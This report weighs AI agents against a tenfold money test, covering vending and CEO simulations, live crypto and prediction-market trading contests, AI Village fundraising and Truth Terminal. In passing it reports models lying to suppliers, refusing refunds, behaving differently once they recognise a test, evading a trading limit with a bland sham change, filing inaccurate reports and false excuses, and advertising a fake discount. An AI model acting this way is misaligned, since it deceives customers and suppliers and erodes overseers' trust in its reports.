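Astra's simulated profit from one machine was larger than the combined sales of Andon Labs' seven real machines up to August 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the real machines ran on older models and most had probably been operating for less than a year. Still, it is much easier to make a profit when a simulation's designers guarantee demand than when the customers are a few hundred office workers.

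CEO-Bench also reduces the product to a single quality score, because Chen and colleagues had found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing the product. Spending on development raises the score, and the model never has to think of something that people want, which is the first task in Suleyman's test.

### Identity checks and hostile customers

Neither simulation requires the model to prove its identity. A vending agent starts with a working bank account and email address, and NovaMind already exists as a company. Agents working outside simulations have lost time to bot checks, broken card payments and forms that ask for a date of birth. Chen and colleagues also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising to keep each run affordable.

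Vending-Bench 2 includes hostile suppliers and unhappy customers, but its buyers cannot spend weeks talking the manager into discounts, as the staff did in Project Vend. Rivals appear only in a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against two other models, a drop of 27%. The lower average is still 21 times its starting money.

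Simulated suppliers may also be too easy to fool. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda but told another wholesaler that its supplier charged $1.00, and the wholesaler matched the invented price. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, and that Opus 5.5 and Grok refused refunds to customers. In a real business, the wholesaler could ask for an invoice and customers could dispute the card payment.

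Chen and colleagues criticised Vending-Bench because a language model playing the supplier can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Their own simulator relies almost entirely on fixed rules. But lying cannot explain all the high scores in Vending-Bench 2, because Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied. Under the strict reading, the deception would disqualify the other models' results even if the money were real.

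### Rent, labour and running cost

In the simulation, the model pays $730 a year for the vending location and nothing for restocking. Andon Labs charges a fee to restock its real machines. Paying someone to restock the simulated machine for an hour a day at $24 an hour, the wage one of Andon Market's employees negotiated, would cost $8,760 a year. Astra's multiple would fall from 31 to 13.5, which is still above ten.

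Computing costs make even less difference in the simulations. Deducting the $810 model fee from Astra's balance lowers its multiple to 29.4. This deduction may count some of the cost twice, because the model's instructions include a charge of $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5's best run cost $265, which is negligible next to $12.6 million.

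A real year would cost much more than a simulated one because it involves far more work. A full run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 8 to 16 per simulated day. Bottleneck Labs' app agent made 1,129 tool requests in one real day. Andon Market's model cost about $6,500 a month, or $78,000 a year at that rate, which is five times Astra's final balance. A single vending machine takes less work to run than a boutique, so $78,000 is probably too high, but a cost of about $15,000 would erase Astra's profit.

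### Models that recognise the test

Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in a test and recalled details of the published paper, including the rules that set demand for each product. 新智元 reports that Fable treated customer complaints as exam questions and suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution.

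A model that recognises the test could score higher or lower than it otherwise would. It can set better prices if it remembers the demand rules, but it may turn down good deals if it expects a trap. It may also lie more readily if it believes that no real person is reading its emails. Fable 5.2 finished 12th in the simulation, yet it made 11 of the 12 sales in Make Me a Million-Bench, where its customers were real.

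## Language models trading live with real money

Traders need no product, premises or staff, and they do not have to find customers, because a busy exchange nearly always has somebody willing to take the other side of a deal. Trading therefore avoids most of the obstacles that held back agents running real businesses, and a model can do it for weeks without help. Even so, in each of the three best-documented contests, which ran between October 2025 and March 2026, the models together lost between about a quarter and a third of their starting money. The best reported account grew by 35%.

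### Season 1 of Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a post by Nof1, the start-up that runs the contest, explains the first season, which lasted from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account. The model could open a trade, close one or do nothing. For each new trade, it chose the size and exit prices.

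Nof1 held almost everything else constant. All six models had the same prompt and data, and they could trade only six coins. They had no news, no web search and no record of their earlier decisions.

The prompt also included some trading strategy. In early tests the models traded too often, and fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 required an exit plan for every trade, encouraged fewer and larger bets, and let the models use leverage. It also reversed the order of the price lists, because several models had read the newest price as the oldest.

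### Perpetual futures, leverage and liquidation

The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Traders can use them to bet that Bitcoin will rise ("going long") or fall ("going short") without owning any. Small regular payments between the two sides keep the contract's price close to Bitcoin's.

Leverage lets a trader hold a position larger than the money put up for it. With $1,000 and leverage of 10, a trader can hold $10,000 of Bitcoin contracts. If the price rises 5%, the position gains $500, half the trader's money. If it falls 10%, the trader would lose the whole $1,000. The exchange closes the position shortly before that point to keep the trader out of debt, and this forced sale is called liquidation.

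Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a trade of this kind on the second day. It used 20x leverage to buy contracts on 0.62 Bitcoin, worth about $67,000, with about $3,350 of its own money. Bitcoin rose 2.75% in under 16 hours, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees. A 3.75% fall would have triggered liquidation, but Claude had set an order to sell if the price fell 1.5% below where it bought.

### Final balances

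ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports different losses for four of the models. The scores in the table are based on Azhang's figures.

| Model | Azhang's balance | Balance implied by Protos | Multiple | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
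| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 | 0.58 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 | 0.54 | −0.26 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 | 0.42 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| All six | $42,298 | $43,171 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

Protos reports larger losses than Azhang for GPT-5 and Gemini but smaller ones for Claude and Grok, so the six models kept 70% of their money on one list and 72% on the other. Part of the difference may be a mix-up of names, since Azhang's figure for Gemini is within $25 of Protos' figure for Grok, and his figure for Grok is within $125 of Protos' for Gemini. The $1,120 difference for Claude may instead come from a trade that was still open when Azhang took his figures. Protos' figures are probably closer to the final accounts, since they match the percentages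 in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

Some reports of larger losses date from the middle of the season. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* reported losses of 80% in its headline while the models were still trading. At the end of the season, no model's loss exceeded 63% on either list.

### A doubling that lasted a few days

The standings looked much better after nine days, when DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. At that pace, DeepSeek would have reached a tenfold return in another 17 days, but it lost more than half of its money in the final week.

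Qwen's final result was also close to a passing pace. A gain of 22% every 17 days, repeated continuously, would multiply the money tenfold in about six and a half months. But DeepSeek's collapse is a good reason not to extrapolate from 17 days of leveraged trading.

Qwen may have won partly because it bet more. In Nof1's early tests it took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. A contest ranked by profit favours large bets, because among lucky traders, those who bet the most finish first.

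Fees reduced every result. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and would have gained about $3,900 without them. Gemini made 238 trades, compared with 38 for Claude, and paid $1,331 in fees. That was less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, so most of the loss came from poor choices about what to buy and sell.

### Season 1.5

The next season began in November 2025 with $320,000. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reports that eight models bet on US stocks in four parallel contests, with $10,000 for each model in each contest. They traded tokens that track technology stocks, according to Sina, so they never owned shares. This season the models also had access to news and a memory. One contest was a baseline. In another, models were told to protect their capital, in a third they could see their rivals' results, and in the last they had to use high leverage in every trade.

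After two weeks, the models had lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 accounts had made a profit, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). That is a multiple of about 0.67 and a log score of −0.18. The models did no better than in season 1, despite having more information and trading in a different market.

xAI's Grok 4.20 did best. It gained 34.59% in the contest where it could see its rivals, for a log score of 0.13, and 12.11% across all four. Its other three accounts must therefore have gained less than 5% on average. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* reports a slightly lower average balance of $11,060 and describes Grok 4.20 as the only model to finish in profit. This is compatible with six profitable accounts, since another model could win one contest and lose more in the others.

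Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. Frequent trading is expensive, but comparing two accounts isn't enough to establish that Grok succeeded because it traded less.

Season 2 had yet to begin as of 27 November 2026, Sina reported. SUI Group, which helped lead a $15 million investment in Nof1 in May, said Nof1 would develop its own models for the season. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them.

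### Betting on the weather

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 20%. To make money, a model has to find events the market has priced wrongly.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost money. The models could search the web and keep notes, but they could not borrow or put more than 15% of an account into one market.

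| Model | Final balance | Multiple | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | $8,398 | 0.84 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | $7,999 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $7,950 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $7,409 | 0.74 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $6,950 | 0.70 | −0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $6,925 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| All six | $45,631 | 0.76 | −0.12 |

The contest mostly tested weather forecasting. Depending on the model, between 71% and 97% of the bets that resolved were on weather, such as the next day's temperature in New York. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% in early February after 17 days of correct predictions, but then lost 9% of its account in one session when several related bets failed together.

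Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to the accuracy of their first predictions and rule out luck. That conclusion is too confident, because each model had only one account and a winning bet earns more when the contract was cheap. A trader who buys only 10-cent contracts can lose 85% of the time and still make money. GLM-4.7 finished first although it won 31% of its settled bets, while Grok 4.20 won 52%.

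The losses averaged about $5 for each of the 2,916 trades. Trading costs may explain much of this, since the gap between the buying and selling price on these markets is often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell at only 48 has immediately lost 4%.

The same six models also traded real money on Polymarket, another prediction market, for the last four weeks of the experiment, and lost 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a 22.6% loss on Kalshi over the same weeks, but that figure looks too high, because the average Kalshi account fell by only about 12% between 14 February and the end. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best Polymarket result, exactly 0%, because it never traded, and doing nothing had also won Andon Labs' business contest.

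### Live prices without real money

Some contests use live prices but simulated money. Newer models in *Prediction Arena* traded this way for three days, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% on Polymarket. Simulated trades always go through, but the models trading real money often found nobody willing to trade at their price.

The University of Hong Kong's trading contest probably used real money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that each started with $100,000, the sum in Suleyman's test, and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks from April 2026. Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. The school calls this live trading, but mentions only live market data and doesn't say that the combined $1 million was real. If it was, Qwen's log score would be 0.04.

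### How trading scores on each condition

Trading comes closer than any of the shops to running without human supervision. It also leaves out most of the work that Suleyman described.

| Condition | Alpha Arena | Prediction Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting money | Met, with $10,000 an account | Met, with $10,000 an account |
| A deadline | Met | Doubtful, since a 34-day trial continued for another 23 days |
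| No human decisions | Met during the run | Met for individual trades, with people monitoring |
| Lawful and honest conduct | No reported breach | No reported breach |
| Gains from selling or trading | Met by trading only | Met by trading only |
| Realised cash after running costs | Model costs not deducted | Model costs not deducted |

None of these accounts passes under the strict reading, because none came close to growing tenfold. Even one that did would pass only under Suleyman's 2026 wording, because a trading model doesn't have to think of a product, deal with a factory or persuade anyone to buy.

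Nof1 made its decisions before trading started, choosing the exchange, the coins, the data and part of the strategy, much as Andon Labs chose a street shop for Luna. The strict reading of the test allows instructions written in advance, but they leave the model with fewer decisions to make. A stronger trial would give the model $100,000 and let it decide what to trade and which data to buy.

A model has little contact with people it could mislead when trading, so a trading record without deception is weak evidence of honesty. In one early test, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Its private reasoning included complaints about the limit, but the model submitted a pointless change of plan with a bland explanation and then went back to holding.

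Account values in these markets are close to realised cash because a trader can close a Bitcoin position on Hyperliquid within seconds. A large holding of an obscure token that somebody has given to an agent can't be sold that easily. Running costs are less clear. Claude's Bitcoin trade involved 443 requests to the model in under 16 hours, and at that rate a full season would take about 11,500 requests. These would cost about $115 at one cent each, and a price of just over 4 cents each would erase DeepSeek's $489 profit.

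Trading can also absorb a much larger stake than an office shop can. Open Bitcoin contracts on Hyperliquid were worth about $2.7 billion when Claude placed its trade. A $1 million account with 20x leverage would hold less than 1% of that.

### The one-in-ten limit

Luck can produce a tenfold trading result fairly often, but there is a limit to how often. In a fair game, a player with no skill neither gains nor loses on average, so the average final balance equals the starting stake. Let p be the chance of finishing with at least ten times the stake. Those wins alone add at least 10 × p stakes to the average, and the other outcomes can't pull it down, because nobody can finish with less than zero. Therefore:

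10 × p ≤ 1, so p ≤ 1/10

The limit also applies to a trader who stops as soon as the balance reaches ten times the stake, because a fair game is still fair when they choose when to stop.

A gambler can reach the one-in-ten limit with a single bet. A prediction-market contract that costs 10 cents pays ten times the stake and, if fairly priced, wins one time in ten. A trader can also reach the limit with leverage. Ignoring fees and early liquidation, 20x leverage doubles the money on a 5% rise and loses it all on a 5% fall. Three doublings in a row have a one-in-eight chance and turn $10,000 into $80,000. Risking that $80,000 to win $20,000 at fair odds then succeeds four times in five, so the overall chance of reaching $100,000 is 1/8 × 4/5, or one in ten.

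Leverage lets a trader pass sooner but does not raise the maximum chance of passing, as long as the exchange closes positions before the trader owes money. A trader who can borrow and lose more than the stake has better odds. For example, someone with $10,000 who may also lose $90,000 of somebody else's money has up to a 53% chance of reaching $100,000, with a 47% chance of ending up $90,000 in debt.

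Fees lower the limit. If a trader can expect to lose a share f of the starting money to costs, the limit becomes (1 − f)/10. Qwen's fees in season 1 came to 16.5% of its stake, which would reduce the limit from 10% to about 8.3%. A market that rises on average raises the limit. If an unskilled trader could expect to gain 20% by holding coins, the limit would be 12%.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

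The chance of a lucky pass grows quickly with the number of traders. For n independent traders who each have a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If ten traders each gamble everything on a tenfold gain, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%, or 58% with fees like Qwen's. With 32 traders, the number of accounts in season 1.5, the chance is 97%. None of the models passed, although they weren't gambling this way.

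An organiser could even guarantee a pass by having ten agents each bet all their money on a different runner in an evenly matched ten-runner race. At fair odds, exactly one agent would finish with ten times its money. Someone who saw only that agent's account might mistake it for an expert.

In a fair game, a trader's chance of ever reaching 2.2 times the stake, as DeepSeek briefly did, can be as high as 45%. If six independent traders each had a 45% chance, at least one would reach that level 97% of the time. The models in season 1 were not independent, since they traded the same coins at the same time, but luck could still explain DeepSeek's peak.

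The winners also failed to repeat their success. Qwen won season 1 but lost money overall in season 1.5, if Finviz is right that only Grok 4.20 made a profit. Grok 4.20 then lost 20% on Kalshi. The markets differed each time, so the models may have had a skill that did not carry over, but luck is the simpler explanation. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle found that each of 11 trading contests had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

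Public contests could also miss the best traders, because a firm with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, with its research and faster trading. The real-money contests used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may trade better.

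### How many passes would be persuasive

Repeated passes are much harder to explain by luck. The table assumes that unskilled traders pass one time in ten, the highest rate possible in a fair game. The last column also assumes that one agent in a hundred is skilled and that skilled agents pass half the time.

| Passes in a row | Chance without skill | Expected among 1,000 unskilled agents | Chance that the agent is skilled |
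|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 56% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 86% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 97% |

On these assumptions, an agent that passes once still has a 95% chance of having been lucky. Three passes in a row would be good evidence of skill if someone had picked the agent in advance. If a thousand agents were trying, we would expect one to pass three times in a row by luck, so four or five passes would be a better standard. The passes should also come from separate periods, because a single long rise in the price of Bitcoin could let the same reckless strategy pass several times.

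Researchers can look for skill without waiting for tenfold gains. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models a total of 91 times on past US stock data, showing them each headline only after its publication time. Wang separated the return that came from general market movements and styles of stock from the part that might reflect skill, and compared each decision with random choices from the same sector on the same day. The models did no better than the random choices, and none of the 91 runs showed statistically significant evidence of skill. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, about half the gap between Qwen's 22% gain in season 1 and Grok 4.20's 12% in season 1.5.

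## Agents raising money for charity

The agents in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, started with no money, unlike the trading models, which each had thousands of dollars to invest. Their first goal was to raise as much as they could for a charity of their choice. They raised about $2,000 in 2025, and their successors raised $510 in a second campaign in 2026. Between the two campaigns, four agents made a combined profit of $255 selling T-shirts and stickers. All three sums are far below the $900,000 gain the test requires, and donations probably shouldn't count towards it.

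### The first campaign

AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, has run the AI Village since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access and talks to the others in a group chat, and the public can watch. Binksmith reports in *Introducing the AI Village* that the agents began by researching charities, and OpenAI's o1 made a spreadsheet to compare them. They chose Helen Keller International, opened a page on the donation site JustGiving and raised $300 in about a week.

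Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,984, with $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. AI Digest replaced weaker models as better ones came out. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout, and it was also the most useful. It set up the JustGiving page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent out a press release and posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum.

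The other agents achieved much less. o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit so that it could post there later, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours, and AI Digest replaced it with GPT-4.1 on the 12th day. GPT-4.1 wrote inaccurate reports about the other agents' work. Even Claude 3.7 wasted time on a thank-you email to donors, because it had made up the address.

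### Help and distraction from viewers

Anyone watching in 2025 could write in the agents' chat. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith says viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. One viewer suggested the picture for the Twitter account, and a human had to explain that the email address was invented. Binksmith thinks agents of that generation could not have got anywhere without such help.

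Viewers also took up a lot of the agents' time. They got Claude 3.7 to make a video game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach mathematics in Spanish. One viewer wanted a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, and another inspired the agents to attempt an OnlyFans page. The agents wasted time on their own too, writing so many documents and progress trackers that AI Digest's staff urged them to do something else.

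Strangers suggested what the agents should do next and fixed what went wrong, which is more help than Suleyman's reading of the test allows. Approving a step is minimal oversight, but these strangers were doing part of the agents' job.

### What an hour of work raised

Four agents worked two hours a day for 30 days, a total of 240 agent-hours, so they raised $8.27 per agent-hour. Those hours are consistent with Tekofsky's figure of 60 hours of footage for each computer. However, GPT-4o was idle for much of its time. If it did no work on its 11 full days, the others raised the money in 218 agent-hours, at $9.10 per agent-hour.

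The agents cost more to run than they raised. The organisers put computation and infrastructure at about $3,700 a month, or roughly $15 per agent-hour if the season took one month. In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who came up with the idea for the Village, estimated that running four agents continuously would cost $400,000 a year, or about $11 per agent-hour. Neither figure includes the staff who built and maintained the Village.

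### The 2026 campaign

The agents marked the Village's first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders. Claude Opus 4.6 created the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (Claude Opus 46 Model, 2026), and set a goal of $5,000. According to AI Digest, the campaign closed with $510 from 17 donors, about a tenth of the goal.

The agents produced far more than their predecessors had. They built a 29-page website, two games and a quiz for donors, made two YouTube videos, and wrote a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. For a while they thought they were ahead of the first campaign, because they believed it had raised only $232. A staff member corrected that campaign's total to $1,984 in mid-April, when the agents had raised about $300.

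Much of the agents' promotion reached no potential donors. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that they aimed most of their appeals at other AIs, having spent the previous week talking to AI agents outside the Village. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 attracted barely ten followers on Twitter, while Claude 3.7 had attracted hundreds the year before.

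A new rule strictly banned the agents from unsolicited outreach to humans, according to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). During the campaign, AI Digest introduced a tool for requesting exceptions. Binksmith says staff approve a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient, because agents often overestimated how welcome their messages would be. This sensibly protects strangers, but most fundraising appeals would fail this test because they ask for money and offer little in return. The agents needed no approval to contact other AIs.

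The agents still had some human help. One supporter, Minuteandone, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had treated as impossible. Minuteandone also reported broken links, suggested making a game and complained that the site's thank-you letters were misleading because the agents had not written them personally.

### Why the second campaign raised less

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow the agents. Viewers were the main donors in 2025, but in 2026 they could no longer join the chat. Agents had also become a normal part of many people's work, so an AI-run fundraiser was less novel.

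This is plausible, but the two campaigns differed in too many ways to prove it.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International, then also the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Main agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contacting strangers | No approval rule reported | Only with staff approval |
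| Novelty | First campaign of its kind | A repeat |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |

Donations fell by 74%, but the totals don't show how much of that was due to the models and how much to the other changes. The better models may have made no difference, or they may have doubled donations while the other changes cut them by 87%. The newer models may also have been worse at fundraising. Chance could matter too, because a single $500 donor would nearly have doubled the 2026 total.

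Tekofsky makes the same point, comparing the Village to anthropology rather than a laboratory experiment. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, also calls it a field site in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). To isolate the effect of the chat, AI Digest could run two campaigns at the same time, with the same models and charity, and open only one to viewers. It would have to repeat this several times because each campaign has so few donors.

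### T-shirts and stickers

In the summer of 2025, AI Digest asked four agents to open competing merchandise shops in a three-week contest. The agents mostly used Printful, a company that prints and ships each item after a customer orders it, so they needed no money for stock. They had no advertising budget. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the official results.

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit margin |
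|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 34% |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | 21% |
| All four | 44 | $979 | $255 | 26% |

Unlike every business in Make Me a Million-Bench, all four shops made a profit before running costs. They had no advertising to pay for, and the Village's viewers were a ready audience. The agents kept poor track of their sales, though, with Opus putting its orders at 40 and o3 putting its own at zero.

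Viewers at first helped the agents by solving CAPTCHAs. They also falsely told the agents that demand was surging for squirrels, then bears, then goldfish. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that these messages led it to replace its own design with a Japanese bear. AI Digest then closed the chat to see how the agents would do without advice. Staff still stepped in when Gemini blamed software bugs for problems caused mostly by its own misclicks.

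Opus marketed its shop by publishing more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a free publishing site. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, some advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 tested the checkout and published an article saying the discount did not exist. Opus's claim fails the honesty condition, so its winning shop would be disqualified under the strict reading, whatever its profit.

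Some purchases look more like donations than ordinary sales. One viewer bought an extra-small T-shirt that was too small to wear, because Opus had not offered any other size. The four agents worked two hours each weekday, about 120 hours in total, so customers spent about $8.16 per agent-hour. Donors had given almost exactly as much per agent-hour in the spring. This may be a coincidence, but the Village's supporters seem to have been about as generous in both cases. However, about three-quarters of the merchandise money went on making and delivering the goods.

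### How to score an agent that starts with nothing

These agents have no starting money, so they have no multiple. Adding their earnings to an imaginary $100,000 would give them one, but they would score well mostly because they never had money to lose. The first campaign would have a multiple of 1.02 and a log score of 0.01, well ahead of Luna's multiple of 0.62 at Andon Market, but an agent that did nothing would have a multiple of 1.00.

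The money received is more informative when compared with the $900,000 gain needed for a pass and with the cost of running the agents. The 2025 trials cost an estimated $11 to $15 per agent-hour to run (see table). By mid-2026 the whole Village, with more than 15 agents, cost about $10,000 a month. Four of those agents did most of the fundraising that spring, so their share of the cost was perhaps $2,700 a month.

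| Trial | Money received | Share of $900,000 | Increase needed | Estimated running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign | $1,984 in donations | 0.22% | 454-fold | $2,700 to $3,700 |
| Merchandise contest | $255 in profit | 0.03% | 3,529-fold | $1,400 to $1,850 |
| 2026 campaign | $510 in donations | 0.06% | 1,765-fold | About $2,700 a month |

All three trials cost more than they raised. The 2025 campaign came closest to breaking even, raising 54 to 72 cents for each dollar spent on running the agents. AI Digest could have given more to charity by donating its computing budget, but the purpose of the Village was to find out what agents can do.

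Working more hours would not be a practical way for the agents to turn $100,000 into $1 million. At $8.27 raised per agent-hour, raising the other $900,000 would take about 109,000 agent-hours, or 25 agents working day and night for six months. Running them would cost at least $1.2 million, more than they would raise. They would also need 30,000 donors giving $30 each, and the Village's audience gave far less than that.

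The running cost also omits what the agents got for free, chiefly publicity. AI Digest had about 15,000 mailing-list subscribers by June 2025, according to its *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, and TechCrunch had covered the Village. An unknown person starting a charity appeal would have had neither.

### Whether donations count as earnings

There is a reasonable case for counting donations. Charities pay professional fundraisers because persuading people to give is difficult and valuable work. The agents had to choose a cause, set up a way to pay and attract attention, and running a shop takes much the same skills. Donors also get something for their money, such as the satisfaction of helping or the fun of taking part in an experiment, and many businesses sell little more than that.

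A donor buys nothing from the agent. A customer who pays $20 for a T-shirt thinks it is worth at least $20, and the seller has to keep making things people value. A donor to Doctors Without Borders is paying for medical care that the agent doesn't provide. The charity's reputation also affects how much people give, and some donors might have given the same money to charity anyway.

The case against counting the donations is stronger, partly because the agents never owned the money. Donations on the 2026 page went straight to Doctors Without Borders, so the agents could not have spent or reinvested them. A human fundraiser earns a fee for the work, and the donations belong to the charity. If the agents had charged a 10% commission in 2025, they would have earned $198. That commission would count under the strict reading, because the charity would be buying the agents' service.

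Gifts to the agent itself are a harder case because the agent can spend them. Some crypto agents have received tokens worth far more than the Village raised. The objection that the giver buys nothing still applies.

### Giving because the recipient is an AI

Some people gave to the Village's campaigns at least partly because AI agents were running them. The 2026 donation page displays messages from five donors, and all five congratulate or encourage the agents. One donor began, "You guys are precious!!" and another wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." Only two mention that the cause is good. People who leave messages may be unusually fond of the agents, so the other donors may have cared more about the charity.

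This kind of appeal is hard to scale up because the novelty wears off, as it probably did at Mona's café. A human with the same website and videos might have raised less than $510. The Village's donations are therefore weak evidence of what its agents could earn once people are used to them.

Kokotajlo anticipated the problem in a fictional history of the Village. In late 2026, the agents decide that they are succeeding only "because of the gimmick of being AIs". They start a video game company to prove themselves, and it fails badly.

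*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. Most offered articles or other services, but they also appealed for sympathy. One agent, Yun, wrote that every action drained its token budget, and its profile picture looked like a child. Yun had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, and its paid listing had received no orders in 26 days.

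## Crypto agents with token wealth and claims that the test is passed

Truth Terminal, a chatbot on the social network X, received far more from strangers than the AI Village's agents did. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and by January 2025 it held donated crypto tokens with a paper value of about $43 million, 860 times the grant. Metatrends declared the tenfold test passed based on a much smaller valuation of the same wallet. Truth Terminal fails the test under both readings, because the tokens were gifts and people managed them.

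### From a joke to a grant

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built Truth Terminal. In early 2024 he set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude to talk to each other without a human, and they held about 9,000 conversations. Pirate Wires reports that in one of these the copies invented a religion based on "goatse", a notorious shock image from the early web.

Ayrey then trained another model on his own chats with Claude, hoping to create an AI version of himself. A coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests, and the resulting model made crude jokes and repeatedly brought up goatse. He gave it an X account in mid-2024.

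Andreessen began following the account when it had a few dozen followers, according to Helm in *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* The model told him it needed money for a processor, some tuning and "financial security". It also asked for a stipend for Ayrey, the Daily Dot reports. Andreessen agreed to a one-time grant and sent 0.866 Bitcoin.

Even this payment needed human help. The model had added the word "reflections" to the end of its Bitcoin address, and Ayrey removed it, as he admits in a post quoted in Moneycessity's *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*.

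Someone else created the token that made the model famous, but during the negotiation the model also pitched a different one that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users then began replying to the model in the hope of qualifying.

### Goatseus Maximus and the gifts that followed

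In October 2024, a stranger created a memecoin called GOAT based on Truth Terminal's posts about "Goatseus Maximus". A memecoin is a crypto token based on a joke or a trend, usually with no business behind it. GOAT traded on Solana, a blockchain (a public record of who owns which tokens). Another X user prompted the model to create a Solana wallet, and people sent nearly two million GOAT to it. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin. GOAT's market capitalisation (the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens) later reached $1.3 billion.

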